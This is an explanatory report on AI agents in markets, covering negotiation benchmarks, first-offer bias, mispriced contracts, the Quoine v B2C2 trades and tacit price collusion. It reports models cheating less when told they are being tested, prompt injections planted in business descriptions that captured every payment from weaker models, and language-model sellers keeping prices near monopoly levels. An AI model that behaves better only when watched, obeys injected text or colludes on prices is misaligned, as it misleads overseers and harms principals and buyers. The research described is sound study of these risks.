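A model that recognizes it is being tested may also behave better than it would in real use. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and involved no bargaining, and a model might react differently to a test of its honesty than to a game it is supposed to win. Still,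 the result suggests that tests can understate misconduct as well as exaggerate it.

A firm that tells its agent to care only about profit should expect some models to lie for it. Simulations can't show how often agents lie to real suppliers, because that also depends on the rest of their instructions and on what happens if they are caught.

### Offers designed for the other model's habits

A seller who knows how an agent's model tends to choose can exploit the agent without saying anything false. The clearest example comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study that simulated a market where customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents reply. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a catalogue, questions some of the businesses, receives proposals that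 list items and prices, and pays for one. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

A customer's gain from a purchase is:

U = V × F − P

V is what the full order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the business provides every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. P is the price paid. If a meal costs $12 on average, V is $24. A customer who pays $11 gains $13 if the restaurant provides everything requested, but loses $11 if it lacks the outdoor seating they asked for. The study's measure of welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

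When the search tool gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total welfare. With ordinary keyword search, the leading models did worse but still beat a rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right items. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

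Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of this drop came from a bias toward the first proposal to arrive. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and seldom chose the third. The researchers put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was sometimes smaller. For example, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

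An agent's bias toward the first offer saves time and does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but it costs money when a worse offer arrives sooner. Suppose one dealer's agent offers a monitor for $95 within a second and another offers the same model for $70 ten seconds later. A student's agent that takes the first acceptable offer pays $25 too much. The law of misrepresentation doesn't help the student, because the faster dealer hasn't misrepresented anything. A rule that the agent must collect three quotes before paying would help.

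The order of a list affects fewer models. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the leading models chose identical businesses about equally often regardless of their position in the list, but the small Qwen3-4B picked the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels. Five small or weak models took the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever ordered the list controlled nearly all their bookings. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered, but their choices differed widely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

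A platform that can tell which model is shopping could therefore show its most expensive rooms to the model least sensitive to price. Kireyev tested the order of options on a page, so the results don't show whether newer agents still favour the first offer they receive.

### Text that gives the other agent orders

Prompt injection works because a language model processes its principal's instructions and a stranger's messages as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between them. An injected instruction can replace an agent's goal, while a lie changes only its beliefs. If the student's agent invents a $65 quote, the dealer's agent still bargains for a high price and refuses to go below $60, so the lie can cost the dealer at most the $40 surplus. If the dealer's agent instead follows instructions injected by the student's agent, it might sell for $10, unless software outside the model blocks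 the sale.

Bansal and colleagues compared false claims with prompt injections by having some businesses put one of five kinds of manipulative text in their descriptions. Three were false claims of the sort that also work on people: fake credentials, made-up reviews, and scares about competitors. The other two were prompt injections, one a plain order to choose the business and the other disguised as an emergency warning about its competitors. The researchers then counted the payments the manipulative businesses received.

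| Model | Fake credentials, reviews and scares | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The emergency version worked in part on restaurant customers |
| GPT-4o | Raised payments | Often captured every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Raised payments, especially credentials and reviews | Often captured every payment |
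| Qwen3-4B | Raised payments, especially credentials and reviews | Often captured every payment |

These models are now outdated, and the stronger ones were already hard to fool in 2025. However, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that invented cues attached to a worse option could still lead models to pass over the best one. Prompt injection also worked on negotiating agents in the MIT competition.

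Fixed attacks are a weak test. Bansal and colleagues tried the same few kinds of text on every model, but a dishonest dealer with a copy of the student's model could revise the text after each failure and send only the version that worked.

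## Mispriced contracts

Suppose the dealer's agent also sells the student a two-year warranty on the monitor for $5. One monitor in ten fails within two years and a replacement costs the dealer $60, so each warranty costs the dealer $6 on average. The warranty is a *mispriced contract*, an agreement whose price differs from the expected value of what it commits the parties to, given the information available. The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. The dealer has mispriced the warranty even if this monitor never fails. By the same reasoning, the café's coffee contract was not mispriced, although the market price later fell.

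The monitor is worth $100 to the student and $60 to the dealer. A contract for goods whose value varies between people is mispriced if the price is above the expected value to the buyer or below the expected cost to the seller, so that one of them should expect to lose money. A bitcoin is worth much the same to everyone, so a contract for one is mispriced if its price is far from the market price.

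### When the other side knows more

A firm's agent can make one offer to buy a smaller company. The company is worth between $0 and $100 million to its owner, with every value equally likely. The owner knows the exact value, but the agent doesn't. The company is always worth 50% more to the firm than to its owner, so any sale would create value.

If the firm offers $60 million and the owner accepts, the firm loses $15 million on average, even though the average company is worth $50 million to the owner and $75 million to the firm. The owner will accept only if the company is worth $60 million or less to the owner. Companies in that range are worth an average of $30 million to their owners and $45 million to the firm.

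A different offer doesn't help. If the firm offers b:

- average value to an owner who accepts: b/2
- average value of that company to the firm: 1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b
- the firm's average result when the owner accepts: 0.75b − b = −0.25b

The firm loses a quarter of whatever it pays, so its best offer is zero and no sale takes place, even though a sale would have created $25 million on average. An offer would be profitable only if the company were worth more than twice as much to the firm as to the owner.

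William Samuelson and Max Bazerman gave people this problem, known as "acquiring a company", in the 1980s, and most of them bid between 50 and 75. The mistake is to ignore what the owner's acceptance reveals about the company's value. The bidder can lose money this way even if the owner doesn't lie or say anything. Since an agent could work out what acceptance would reveal before making the offer, a loss of this kind is an unintended loss.

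Better information can make the purchase worthwhile. If an audit shows that the company is worth at least $50 million to the owner, an offer of $100 million always succeeds, and the firm gets a company worth $112.5 million to it on average. The two sides could also let the price depend on the value. If the firm pays 1.25 times the owner's value, as determined later by an auditor, both sides gain every time. This only works if the auditor can measure that value and the owner can't inflate it.

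The economist George Akerlof described the same problem for a whole market in 1970, using used cars as his example. Suppose half of all used monitors are good and half are faulty. A good one is worth $70 to its owner and $100 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth $20 to its owner and $30 to a buyer. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $65, the average value to them. Owners of good monitors won't sell for that, so only faulty ones remain for sale, and buyers who realize this will pay at most $30. A $30 gain is lost for each good monitor that goes unsold. Economists call this *adverse selection* because the price selects the sellers that buyers would rather avoid.

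An agent with a standing offer is especially exposed to losses. If a dealer's agent offers $50 for any used monitor, it will collect faulty ones worth $30 until somebody checks the stock. Asking sellers about faults doesn't solve the problem, since seller agents in *Thinking Out Loud* hid a fault when disclosing it threatened the sale. Requiring a refund guarantee from sellers works better, because it costs the owner of a good monitor almost nothing, while the owner of a faulty one would have to return the money.

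In an auction, a buyer can overpay even if nobody knows more than anyone else. Suppose five dealers' agents bid for a pallet of returned monitors that any of the dealers could resell for $1,000. The agents estimate its value at $800, $900, $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200, which average out to the correct value. If each agent bids $100 less than its estimate, the one with the highest estimate wins, pays $1,100 and loses its dealer $100. This is called the *winner's curse*, and it happens because the most optimistic bidder wins. To avoid it, each agent has to bid as though its own estimate were the highest. With more bidders, the highest estimate is usually further above the true value, so each agent may need to take more off its estimate, even though the added competition seems to call for a higher bid.

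### A supply contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how language models bargain when one side has private information. A shop's agent buys stock from a manufacturer's agent. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60. The two agents negotiate the number of units, q, and the total payment, T. Only the buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. In each case, actual demand varies around the average with a standard deviation of 10. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything without a deal. Their profits are:

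- buyer: 60 × (expected number of units sold) − T
- seller: T − 30q

A low-demand buyer does best by ordering 40 units. It can expect to sell only about 36 of them, because demand is sometimes below 40 and it can never sell more than it ordered. Expected revenue is about $2,161 and production costs $1,200, so any payment between these figures gives both sides a profit. A high-demand buyer does best by ordering 80 units, which cost $2,400 to make and are expected to bring in about $4,561.

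A high-demand buyer has a reason to pretend that demand is low, because it would sell nearly all of a 40-unit order and make about $239 more from that contract than a low-demand buyer would. The seller therefore has to be wary of a buyer who asks for cheap terms on a small order. In theory, a low-demand buyer can sometimes prove that its demand is low by ordering fewer than 40 units, since the smaller order would cost a high-demand buyer more in lost sales.

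Liang and Xu compared the agents with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers. In this equilibrium, a deal takes 1.25 rounds on average. When the buyer makes the first offer, the two sides agree immediately. When the seller makes it, a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts.

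Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiate 240 times against a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of cases and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains, but took 2.98 rounds on average. Liang and Xu also told the agents how much value each side lost per round. After these losses, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible gains, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark. The lower figure matters only if the delay from each round costs money, as when a shipment is waiting for a manager's approval.

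Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the best quantities for low-demand and high-demand buyers. That would leave a low-demand buyer with about 20 unsold units and a high-demand buyer with 20 too few. This resembles the mistake of bidding for an average company, but it does less harm because the buyer can refuse and propose something else.

Hidden demand also can't cause the seller to lose money in this game, because the seller's profit depends only on the payment, the quantity and its own cost. Knowing less may only reduce its share of the surplus. In the acquiring-a-company problem, by contrast, the buyer's payoff depends on what the owner knows. The supply-chain experiment therefore doesn't test the winner's curse, and its losses have a different cause.

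### Why weaker models need a profit check

Liang and Xu told every agent not to accept a contract with a negative expected profit. The table shows how often at least one side accepted such a contract anyway. It also shows how much of the possible gains each model achieved and how the model split them when it bargained with itself.

| Model | Deals with a loss for one side | Possible gains achieved, ignoring delay | Buyer's share of surplus |
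|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2% | 84.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% | 89.8% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 98.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.7% | 96.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 94.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 99.1% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 98.2% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 99.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 98.7% | 91.4% |

Buyers lost money in 5.1% of deals and sellers in 1.4%, although the buyers knew more. A seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30 and compare the result with the payment. A buyer has the much harder task of estimating how many units it will sell when demand is uncertain. In 109 of the 138 losing deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue.

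Some of the errors were large. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units, expecting a small profit. At $60 a unit, it could have broken even only by selling every unit, and its expected loss was $239.37. A seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

Most of the losing deals came from the two models that don't reason at length before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. These were also among the oldest models tested, so the results can't show whether reasoning or general ability made the difference. Size seems to matter within the Qwen3 family, where the rate of losing deals fell from 5.4% for Qwen3-14B to 1.7% for Qwen3-32B and zero for Qwen3-Max, the largest.

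The errors are more likely to cause a loss when margins are thin. When Liang and Xu raised the retail price from $60 to $120, GPT-4o-mini's rate of loss-making deals fell to 11.8%, probably because an arithmetic mistake had to be larger to cause a loss. A firm might be most tempted to use a cheap model for small, low-margin orders, where its mistakes are most likely to lose money.

Repeating the instruction to refuse bad deals is unlikely to be enough, since the agents already had it. Liang and Xu recommend a *profit check* for weaker models. Before an agent can accept a deal, a separate program calculates the expected profit from the quantity and payment, and blocks the deal if the result is negative. For the $2,400 order, the program would calculate an expected revenue of $2,160.63 and stop the purchase, whether the agent had miscalculated, forgotten its limit or ignored it.

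The check is also worth running on strong models, because it takes almost no resources. When Qwen3-Max traded with itself, no deal left either side with a loss, but three of the 480 deals in which it sold to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro did. At that rate, a firm that signs 10,000 such contracts would have about 60 that leave one side with a loss.

A deal can pass a profit check even if the firm got a bad price. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the seller made about $131 per deal and the buyer $1,405. Both figures are positive, so both sides would have passed. The check also depends on the numbers the firm supplies. If the firm expects to sell 80 units but customers want only 40, an order twice as large as it should be will pass. The check also leaves out the cost of a late delivery or a lawsuit if nobody entered that cost.

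### Terms that nobody priced

An agent buying a monitor for a student may compare the $85 price with the monitor's $100 value to the student and see a gain of $15. But if there is a one-in-four chance that the monitor arrives too late, which would make it worth only $60, its expected value falls to $90. If one monitor in ten also doesn't work and the seller gives no refunds, the expected value falls to $81, and the student should expect to lose $4.

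Liability can cost more than any other term in a contract because claims, though rare, can be very large. Suppose a manufacturer's agent expects a profit of $300 on an order and, to close the deal, agrees to pay for any damage the goods cause. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a $5 million claim, that promise costs $500 on average. The order therefore loses $200 on average, even though the manufacturer will almost certainly never pay a claim on it. An agent that judges its past deals by their results could sign thousands of these contracts before it noticed a problem.

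Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it leaves open what the parties must do in some situations. Nearly every contract is incomplete, since people can't foresee everything, and some conditions are too expensive to write down or too hard to prove in court. The law fills some gaps; in the United States and Britain, for example, a seller who hasn't agreed on a delivery date generally has to deliver within a reasonable time. That rule helps a buyer who gets nothing for six months, but not a student who needed a monitor on Friday and receives it on Monday.

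A gap in a contract can also give one side power over the other later. Suppose the café spends $2,000 on packaging that carries the name of its supplier's blend, but the contract doesn't fix a price for extra coffee. If the café needs more in December, the supplier can charge up to $2,000 above the usual price before the café would do better to buy elsewhere and reprint the packaging. Economists call this *hold-up*. A café that expects hold-up may never order the packaging, even if both sides would have gained from it.

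Language models could make contracts more complete, because an agent can draft and compare clauses at very little cost. But in negotiation tasks run by Liu and colleagues, agents' deals achieved on average only 57% to 67% of the possible joint gain, depending on the model, even though each agent knew what every term was worth to its own side. In real negotiations, agents usually also have to work out what the terms are worth.

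Liu and colleagues also tested whether a buyer could slip a harmful clause past a seller's agent. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme condition. The condition appeared in the prose accompanying the structured contract, and the software couldn't check that prose. One condition let the buyer claim a refund for a hundred years, and another let a tenant renew at the same rent for life.

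If an apartment rents for $2,000 a month and market rents rise by 3% a year, a tenant whose contract has a clause freezing the rent pays about $1,600 a month below the market after 20 years. An agent that checked only the price field would have missed this loss and rated the offer as excellent. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct consistently detected and refused such clauses.

This is encouraging, but it was a small test with one buyer and one seller. The clauses were extreme, and the scripted buyer didn't adapt after a refusal. A dishonest buyer would more likely ask for something that looks normal, such as a 90-day return period on goods that lose half their value in two months. A market could also block hidden clauses by making only the structured fields binding, but then the agents couldn't agree on anything its designers hadn't thought to include.

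### Programs that traded at 250 times the market price

An agent can price every term correctly and still make a terrible deal if its data are wrong. The trades disputed in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020) show how far from the market price such a deal can be. Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded bitcoin, ether and other cryptocurrencies. It also did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, which means constantly offering to buy and sell so that other traders have someone to deal with. A program placed these offers based on prices it collected from other exchanges.

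On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several important systems but forgot to update its trading program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received a warning, because someone had switched off the relevant alerts. Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining orders.

Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange regularly used the available sell orders to estimate what it would cost each borrower to buy the ether they owed. By the night of 19 April, few sell orders remained, all at very high prices. The exchange's software therefore classified both borrowers as at risk of default and began buying ether for them at the best available price.

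The best price available came from B2C2, another market-maker. Its software normally set prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that there might be too few orders, so he programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether to keep the software running. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The exchange made 13 trades between B2C2 and the two borrowers at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin for each ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would have sold for about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. The exchange also failed to check whether the borrowers could pay. It sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

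At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments. But under its terms of use, a completed order was irreversible. Quoine had warned elsewhere on its website that it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this warning was not part of the agreement. B2C2 sued and won in 2019. The judge declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, which had risen sharply in price, and left the amount of compensation to be decided later.

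On appeal, Quoine argued that the borrowers had made a mistake. A court won't normally undo a contract just because one side was mistaken. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set the contract aside if the other side should have known and took unfair advantage.

These rules were hard to apply because no person had known about the trades when the programs made them. Four of the five judges at the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. Both programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so B2C2's software could only carry out choices that Boonen had already made. The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether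 he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. They also considered anything that he or anyone else running the program had learned after he wrote it and before the trades. Otherwise, a trader could discover an error and leave the program running to profit from it.

B2C2 won on this test. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. Boonen had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price and hadn't considered in detail how it might happen. Nothing showed that he knew about Quoine's failure before the trades. The majority also held that the borrowers' mistake was about the circumstances of the trades, not the terms, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

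Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening that night would have concluded. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as B2C2 did when it looked the next morning. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. In his view, people who let software trade for them haven't accepted every result of an obvious breakdown. Reversing the trades would have cost B2C2 only a windfall, and nobody had suggested it would harm anyone else.

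The majority considered this test artificial. The traders had chosen a system in which no person would review a deal before it was made, and they had not negotiated a right to review it afterwards. Letting a court review it would give them a protection they hadn't bargained for. It would also make other trades less certain, because not every error is as obvious as a price 250 times too high. A price twice the usual level in the middle of the night could result from an error or a real shortage.

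Mance's objection is still strong. A programmer can hardly foresee the particular breakdown that will lead to a trade, and a strange price will nearly always have some innocent explanation. The majority's test also favors a programmer who never considers who might accept an absurd offer. The rule about what the programmer should have known reduces this advantage, but it didn't help Quoine.

The majority's test would be even harder to apply to a language model, because its output can vary and no programmer chooses the price it offers. The model might also write in its log that a price must be a mistake and then accept it anyway. If a person read that note and let the agent continue, their knowledge would count under the majority's approach, but it is unclear how the test would apply if nobody read it. The trial judge expected the law to change as courts dealt with programs that could be said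 to have minds of their own. Whether the agent's acceptance binds its principal is a separate question.

The case also shows why an agent needs a reservation price. The exchange's software bought at the best available price, with no maximum. A limit of 0.05 bitcoin would have stopped all 13 trades, although the loans would have remained unpaid for a while. A rule that stops a program when its data run out would not have been enough on its own. Quoine's market-making program did stop placing orders, which emptied the market, so the other programs also needed a way to detect that something was wrong. Prices can also reach absurd levels when two programs keep adjusting them in response to each other, even if both have accurate data.

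### Code that pays out as written

Quoine could reverse the payments because it controlled the exchange's records. With a *smart contract*, there may be nobody who can. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it when certain conditions are met. Buyers and sellers who don't trust each other can use one instead of paying a third party to hold the money.

Suppose the student puts $80 for a monitor into a smart contract that will pay the dealer as soon as the courier's system reports a delivery. The courier delivers an empty box and records it as delivered. A judge would take "delivered" to mean that the student received the monitor, but the contract is written to check only the courier's record, so it pays the dealer the $80.

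The program can also contain a simple mistake. If its author means to pay $80 but enters 8,000, the amount in cents, where the program expects dollars, the program will pay $8,000, provided it holds that much. With an ordinary contract, someone would probably call about the mistake before anyone paid. With the program, the money may be gone before anyone notices, and the payment is as final as one made through x402. The student could still go to court, but would first have to find out who the recipient is and where they can be sued.

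The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016, someone used its code in a way its developers had not intended and moved about a third of its money into an account that other investors didn't control. Under the fund's terms, the code overrode any description of it in words. Some people argued that the withdrawal was therefore allowed, since every investor had agreed to the code and could have read it. Others replied that investors had agreed to an investment fund, not to a flaw that even its developers had missed.

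In July, most of the Ethereum community adopted a change to the blockchain that let investors recover their money. Those who objected kept using the original version, which became Ethereum Classic. The recovery required unusual agreement among thousands of people, which nobody would organize for a loss as small as a student's empty box.

An agent that uses smart contracts faces the same problem as one that reads only the price field. It may understand what the deal is supposed to do, but the payment depends on what the code does. The agent can read the code and test it with small amounts, but The DAO was exploited even though its developers knew its code well. Limits inside the contract are more dependable. A maximum payout of $100 would reduce the $8,000 mistake to $20, and a three-day delay before payment would give the student time to open the box. The delay helps only if someone can stop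 the payment, and then both sides have to trust that person.

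## High prices without any agreement between agents

Two dealers who both ask $95 each make about $17.50 per customer on average, but either could ask $94 and take every customer. They could agree not to do this, or they might hold back out of caution. If each expects the other to answer $94 with $93, neither expects to keep the extra customers for long, so both may leave the price at $95 without ever communicating.

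Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers hold prices above the competitive price without communicating or agreeing to do so. The *competitive price* is the one at which no seller would gain by changing its own price if they competed for a single round.

### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose two shops set their prices once a week. While both charge a high price, each makes a weekly profit of C. A shop that undercuts the other makes D for one week. The other shop then competes for ever after, and both make only N. Let δ be a shop's patience, the value today of a dollar of next week's profit, as in Rubinstein's bargaining model. The shop's two options are worth:

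- keeping the price high: C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)
- undercutting: D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ)

The high price can last if the first is at least as large as the second for both shops. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

If C is $10, D is $16 and N is $6, the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. A shop with patience of 0.5 values leaving its price alone at $20 and undercutting at $22, so it undercuts. A shop with patience of 0.9 values the same choices at $100 and $70, so it leaves its price alone.

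A firm that expects to stay in business easily meets this condition. At 5% interest a year, a dollar next week is worth 99.9 cents today. A firm is less patient if it may close soon or its product is about to go out of date.

However, the formula only shows that a high price can last. Competing every week can last too, since neither shop gains by raising its price alone. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory doesn't predict which outcome a given program will reach. Finding out requires experiments with the program itself.

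### From Q-learning to language models

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can arrive at high prices by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged in the last round. After every round, it adjusts the score of the price it chose, based on the profit it made and the best score available in the next round. It usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random. Two of these programs settled above the competitive price. If one undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

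Real shops seemed unlikely to do this, because Q-learning takes so much training. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) normally trained each Q-learning program until its preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its price once a day would need 274 years to complete that many rounds.

A language model can set prices from the first day. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the kind of market Calvano's group had used. Each sold a slightly different product that cost $1 to make. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both sellers would have charged $1.92. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw the recent prices of both sellers, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to seek the highest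 long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the rival being a program.

Prices ended above the competitive level, and how far above depended on a sentence or two in the prompt. One prompt repeated that profit was the goal and warned against "actions which undermine profitability". Agents given this prompt earned close to monopoly profits, and some priced higher than a monopolist would. The other prompt encouraged experiments and mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Its agents still charged $1.69 on average, about 15% above the competitive price. Agents with the first prompt also said that lower prices usually sell more whenever Fish and colleagues asked, so the remark gave the second group no new information and seems instead to have changed what they paid attention to.

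A newer model behaved similarly. With the first prompt, GPT-5.2 agents averaged $1.79 in February 2026, 22% above the competitive price.

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents kept prices high to avoid starting a price war. To test this, they rewound the experiment to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and had it set its price again. Its price rose by about 4 cents on average. Notes in favour of undercutting lowered it by about as much. The swap also erased the agent's other notes, so these effects don't come only from the new text. Concern about price wars is still a cause of the high prices, but 4 cents is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

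The agents may have overestimated how strongly a rival would respond to a price cut. For every dollar a rival's price had dropped, an agent's next price was on average about 10 cents lower with the first prompt and 2 cents lower with the second. These averages come from ordinary play, and a large, deliberate cut might have provoked a stronger response. Still, the responses were much weaker than the formula's threat of competing for ever.

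### Sellers with different time horizons

Several conditions in that experiment favoured high prices. The sellers aimed for long-run profit, could see each other's prices, had no other rivals and ran on the same model. The prediction that independent agents will raise prices in real markets assumes that these conditions also hold there, or that the differences don't matter.

Keppo and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time in the same kind of market. Their sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with freely available weights. The researchers ran each setup ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and counted prices as settled once all the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. The table compares final prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

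| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two agents that ignore the future | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one that ignores the future | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One large model, one small | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One language model, one trained Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
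| The same, but the program keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | Never |

Keppo and colleagues set patience by writing a discount factor into the prompt, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. An agent with a discount factor of 0 never passes the threshold, so the formula predicts the competitive price whenever an impatient agent is present. The price did fall when a patient agent met an impatient one, but it stayed 10% above the competitive price, so the agents weren't simply following the formula. In one typical run, the patient agent settled at about $1.65 and accepted that its rival would charge slightly less.

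Keppo and colleagues suggest that differences in patience could protect buyers in real markets, for example when start-ups compete with large firms, but this may be too hopeful. Two sellers that both charge $1.80 each make a profit of about 33 per round for every 100 potential customers. The best undercut raises one seller's profit to about 36, and competition lowers each seller's profit to about 22, so the patience threshold is only about 0.26. A start-up with a patience of 0.8 and a large firm with 0.99 would both be well above it. The experiment tested a seller that places no value on future profit, and few real firms are like that.

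Milder impatience had no visible effect on prices in the earlier GPT-4 experiment. Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price was $1.69 with or without this instruction, though agents given the instruction wrote about price wars more often.

The threshold is low because the products differ, so a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. Two dealers selling the same monitor have more to gain from undercutting, since a dealer who charges $94 earns about $34 per customer instead of $17.50. If competition would leave them with nothing, their threshold is about 0.49. Most firms would meet that too, so patience is probably the easiest condition to meet.

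### Seeing what rivals charge

A seller can't punish an undercut it doesn't notice. If the rival notices only with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues show that the threshold becomes:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

For the two shops, the threshold is 0.6 if the rival always notices cheating, 0.75 if it notices half the time and 0.86 if it notices a quarter of the time. The threshold depends on how well the rival can detect cheating, so if only one seller can see everything, that seller is the one tempted to cheat, because its rival can't tell.

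This is roughly what happened when only one agent could see its rival's past prices. In one run, the agent without this information stayed at $1.60. The other tried to lead prices upward, got no response, then tested lower prices from round 41 to round 96 and ended at $1.55.

Most online shops post their prices where rivals can see them, but prices that agents negotiate in private are harder to watch. A supplier that suspects a rival of undercutting it on a parts contract may never learn what the customer paid. Private bargaining might therefore make tacit collusion less likely, though it exposes the customer to other kinds of loss.

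How a firm sets up its agent matters as much as what information is public. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested one model in two set-ups, in a market where the products were identical and the cheapest seller got every customer. In the first set-up, the agent read a full list of past prices, including its rival's, and chose a price every round. In the second, it read a summary of its own results and, only every 25 or 50 rounds, assigned probabilities to a list of prices. Buyers kept 15% of the surplus when both sellers used the first set-up and 95% when both used the second.

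To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed each feature separately in a market where the products differed. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent assigned probabilities instead of naming a price. Hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history each roughly halved the increase over the competitive price.

Hiding rivals' prices doesn't reliably protect buyers. In a market with one agent of the first kind and one that assigned probabilities every round, the price reached about 0.36, the highest allowed, when both could see everything. When the second agent couldn't see its rival's price, the average price was still about 0.26, roughly twice the top of the competitive range. The second agent could tell from its own sales that customers were still buying at high prices. It priced slightly below its rival and took 71% of the profit. These figures come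 from one run each, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### How many sellers it takes

More sellers make undercutting more tempting. If five dealers share the customers at $95, each makes $7 per customer, and an undercutter still makes $34. The threshold rises from 0.49 to 0.79.

Keppo and colleagues found the same tendency, but their percentages overstate it because they compared every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, at about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The agents' prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above these levels, so even the five sellers, who failed to agree on a price, weren't competing fully. Their 15% may be an underestimate, because their prices never settled and the average uses the lowest final price in each run.

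The three sellers charged an average of $2.00, exactly what a monopolist who owned all three would charge. However, the agents may have favored that price because it is a round number.

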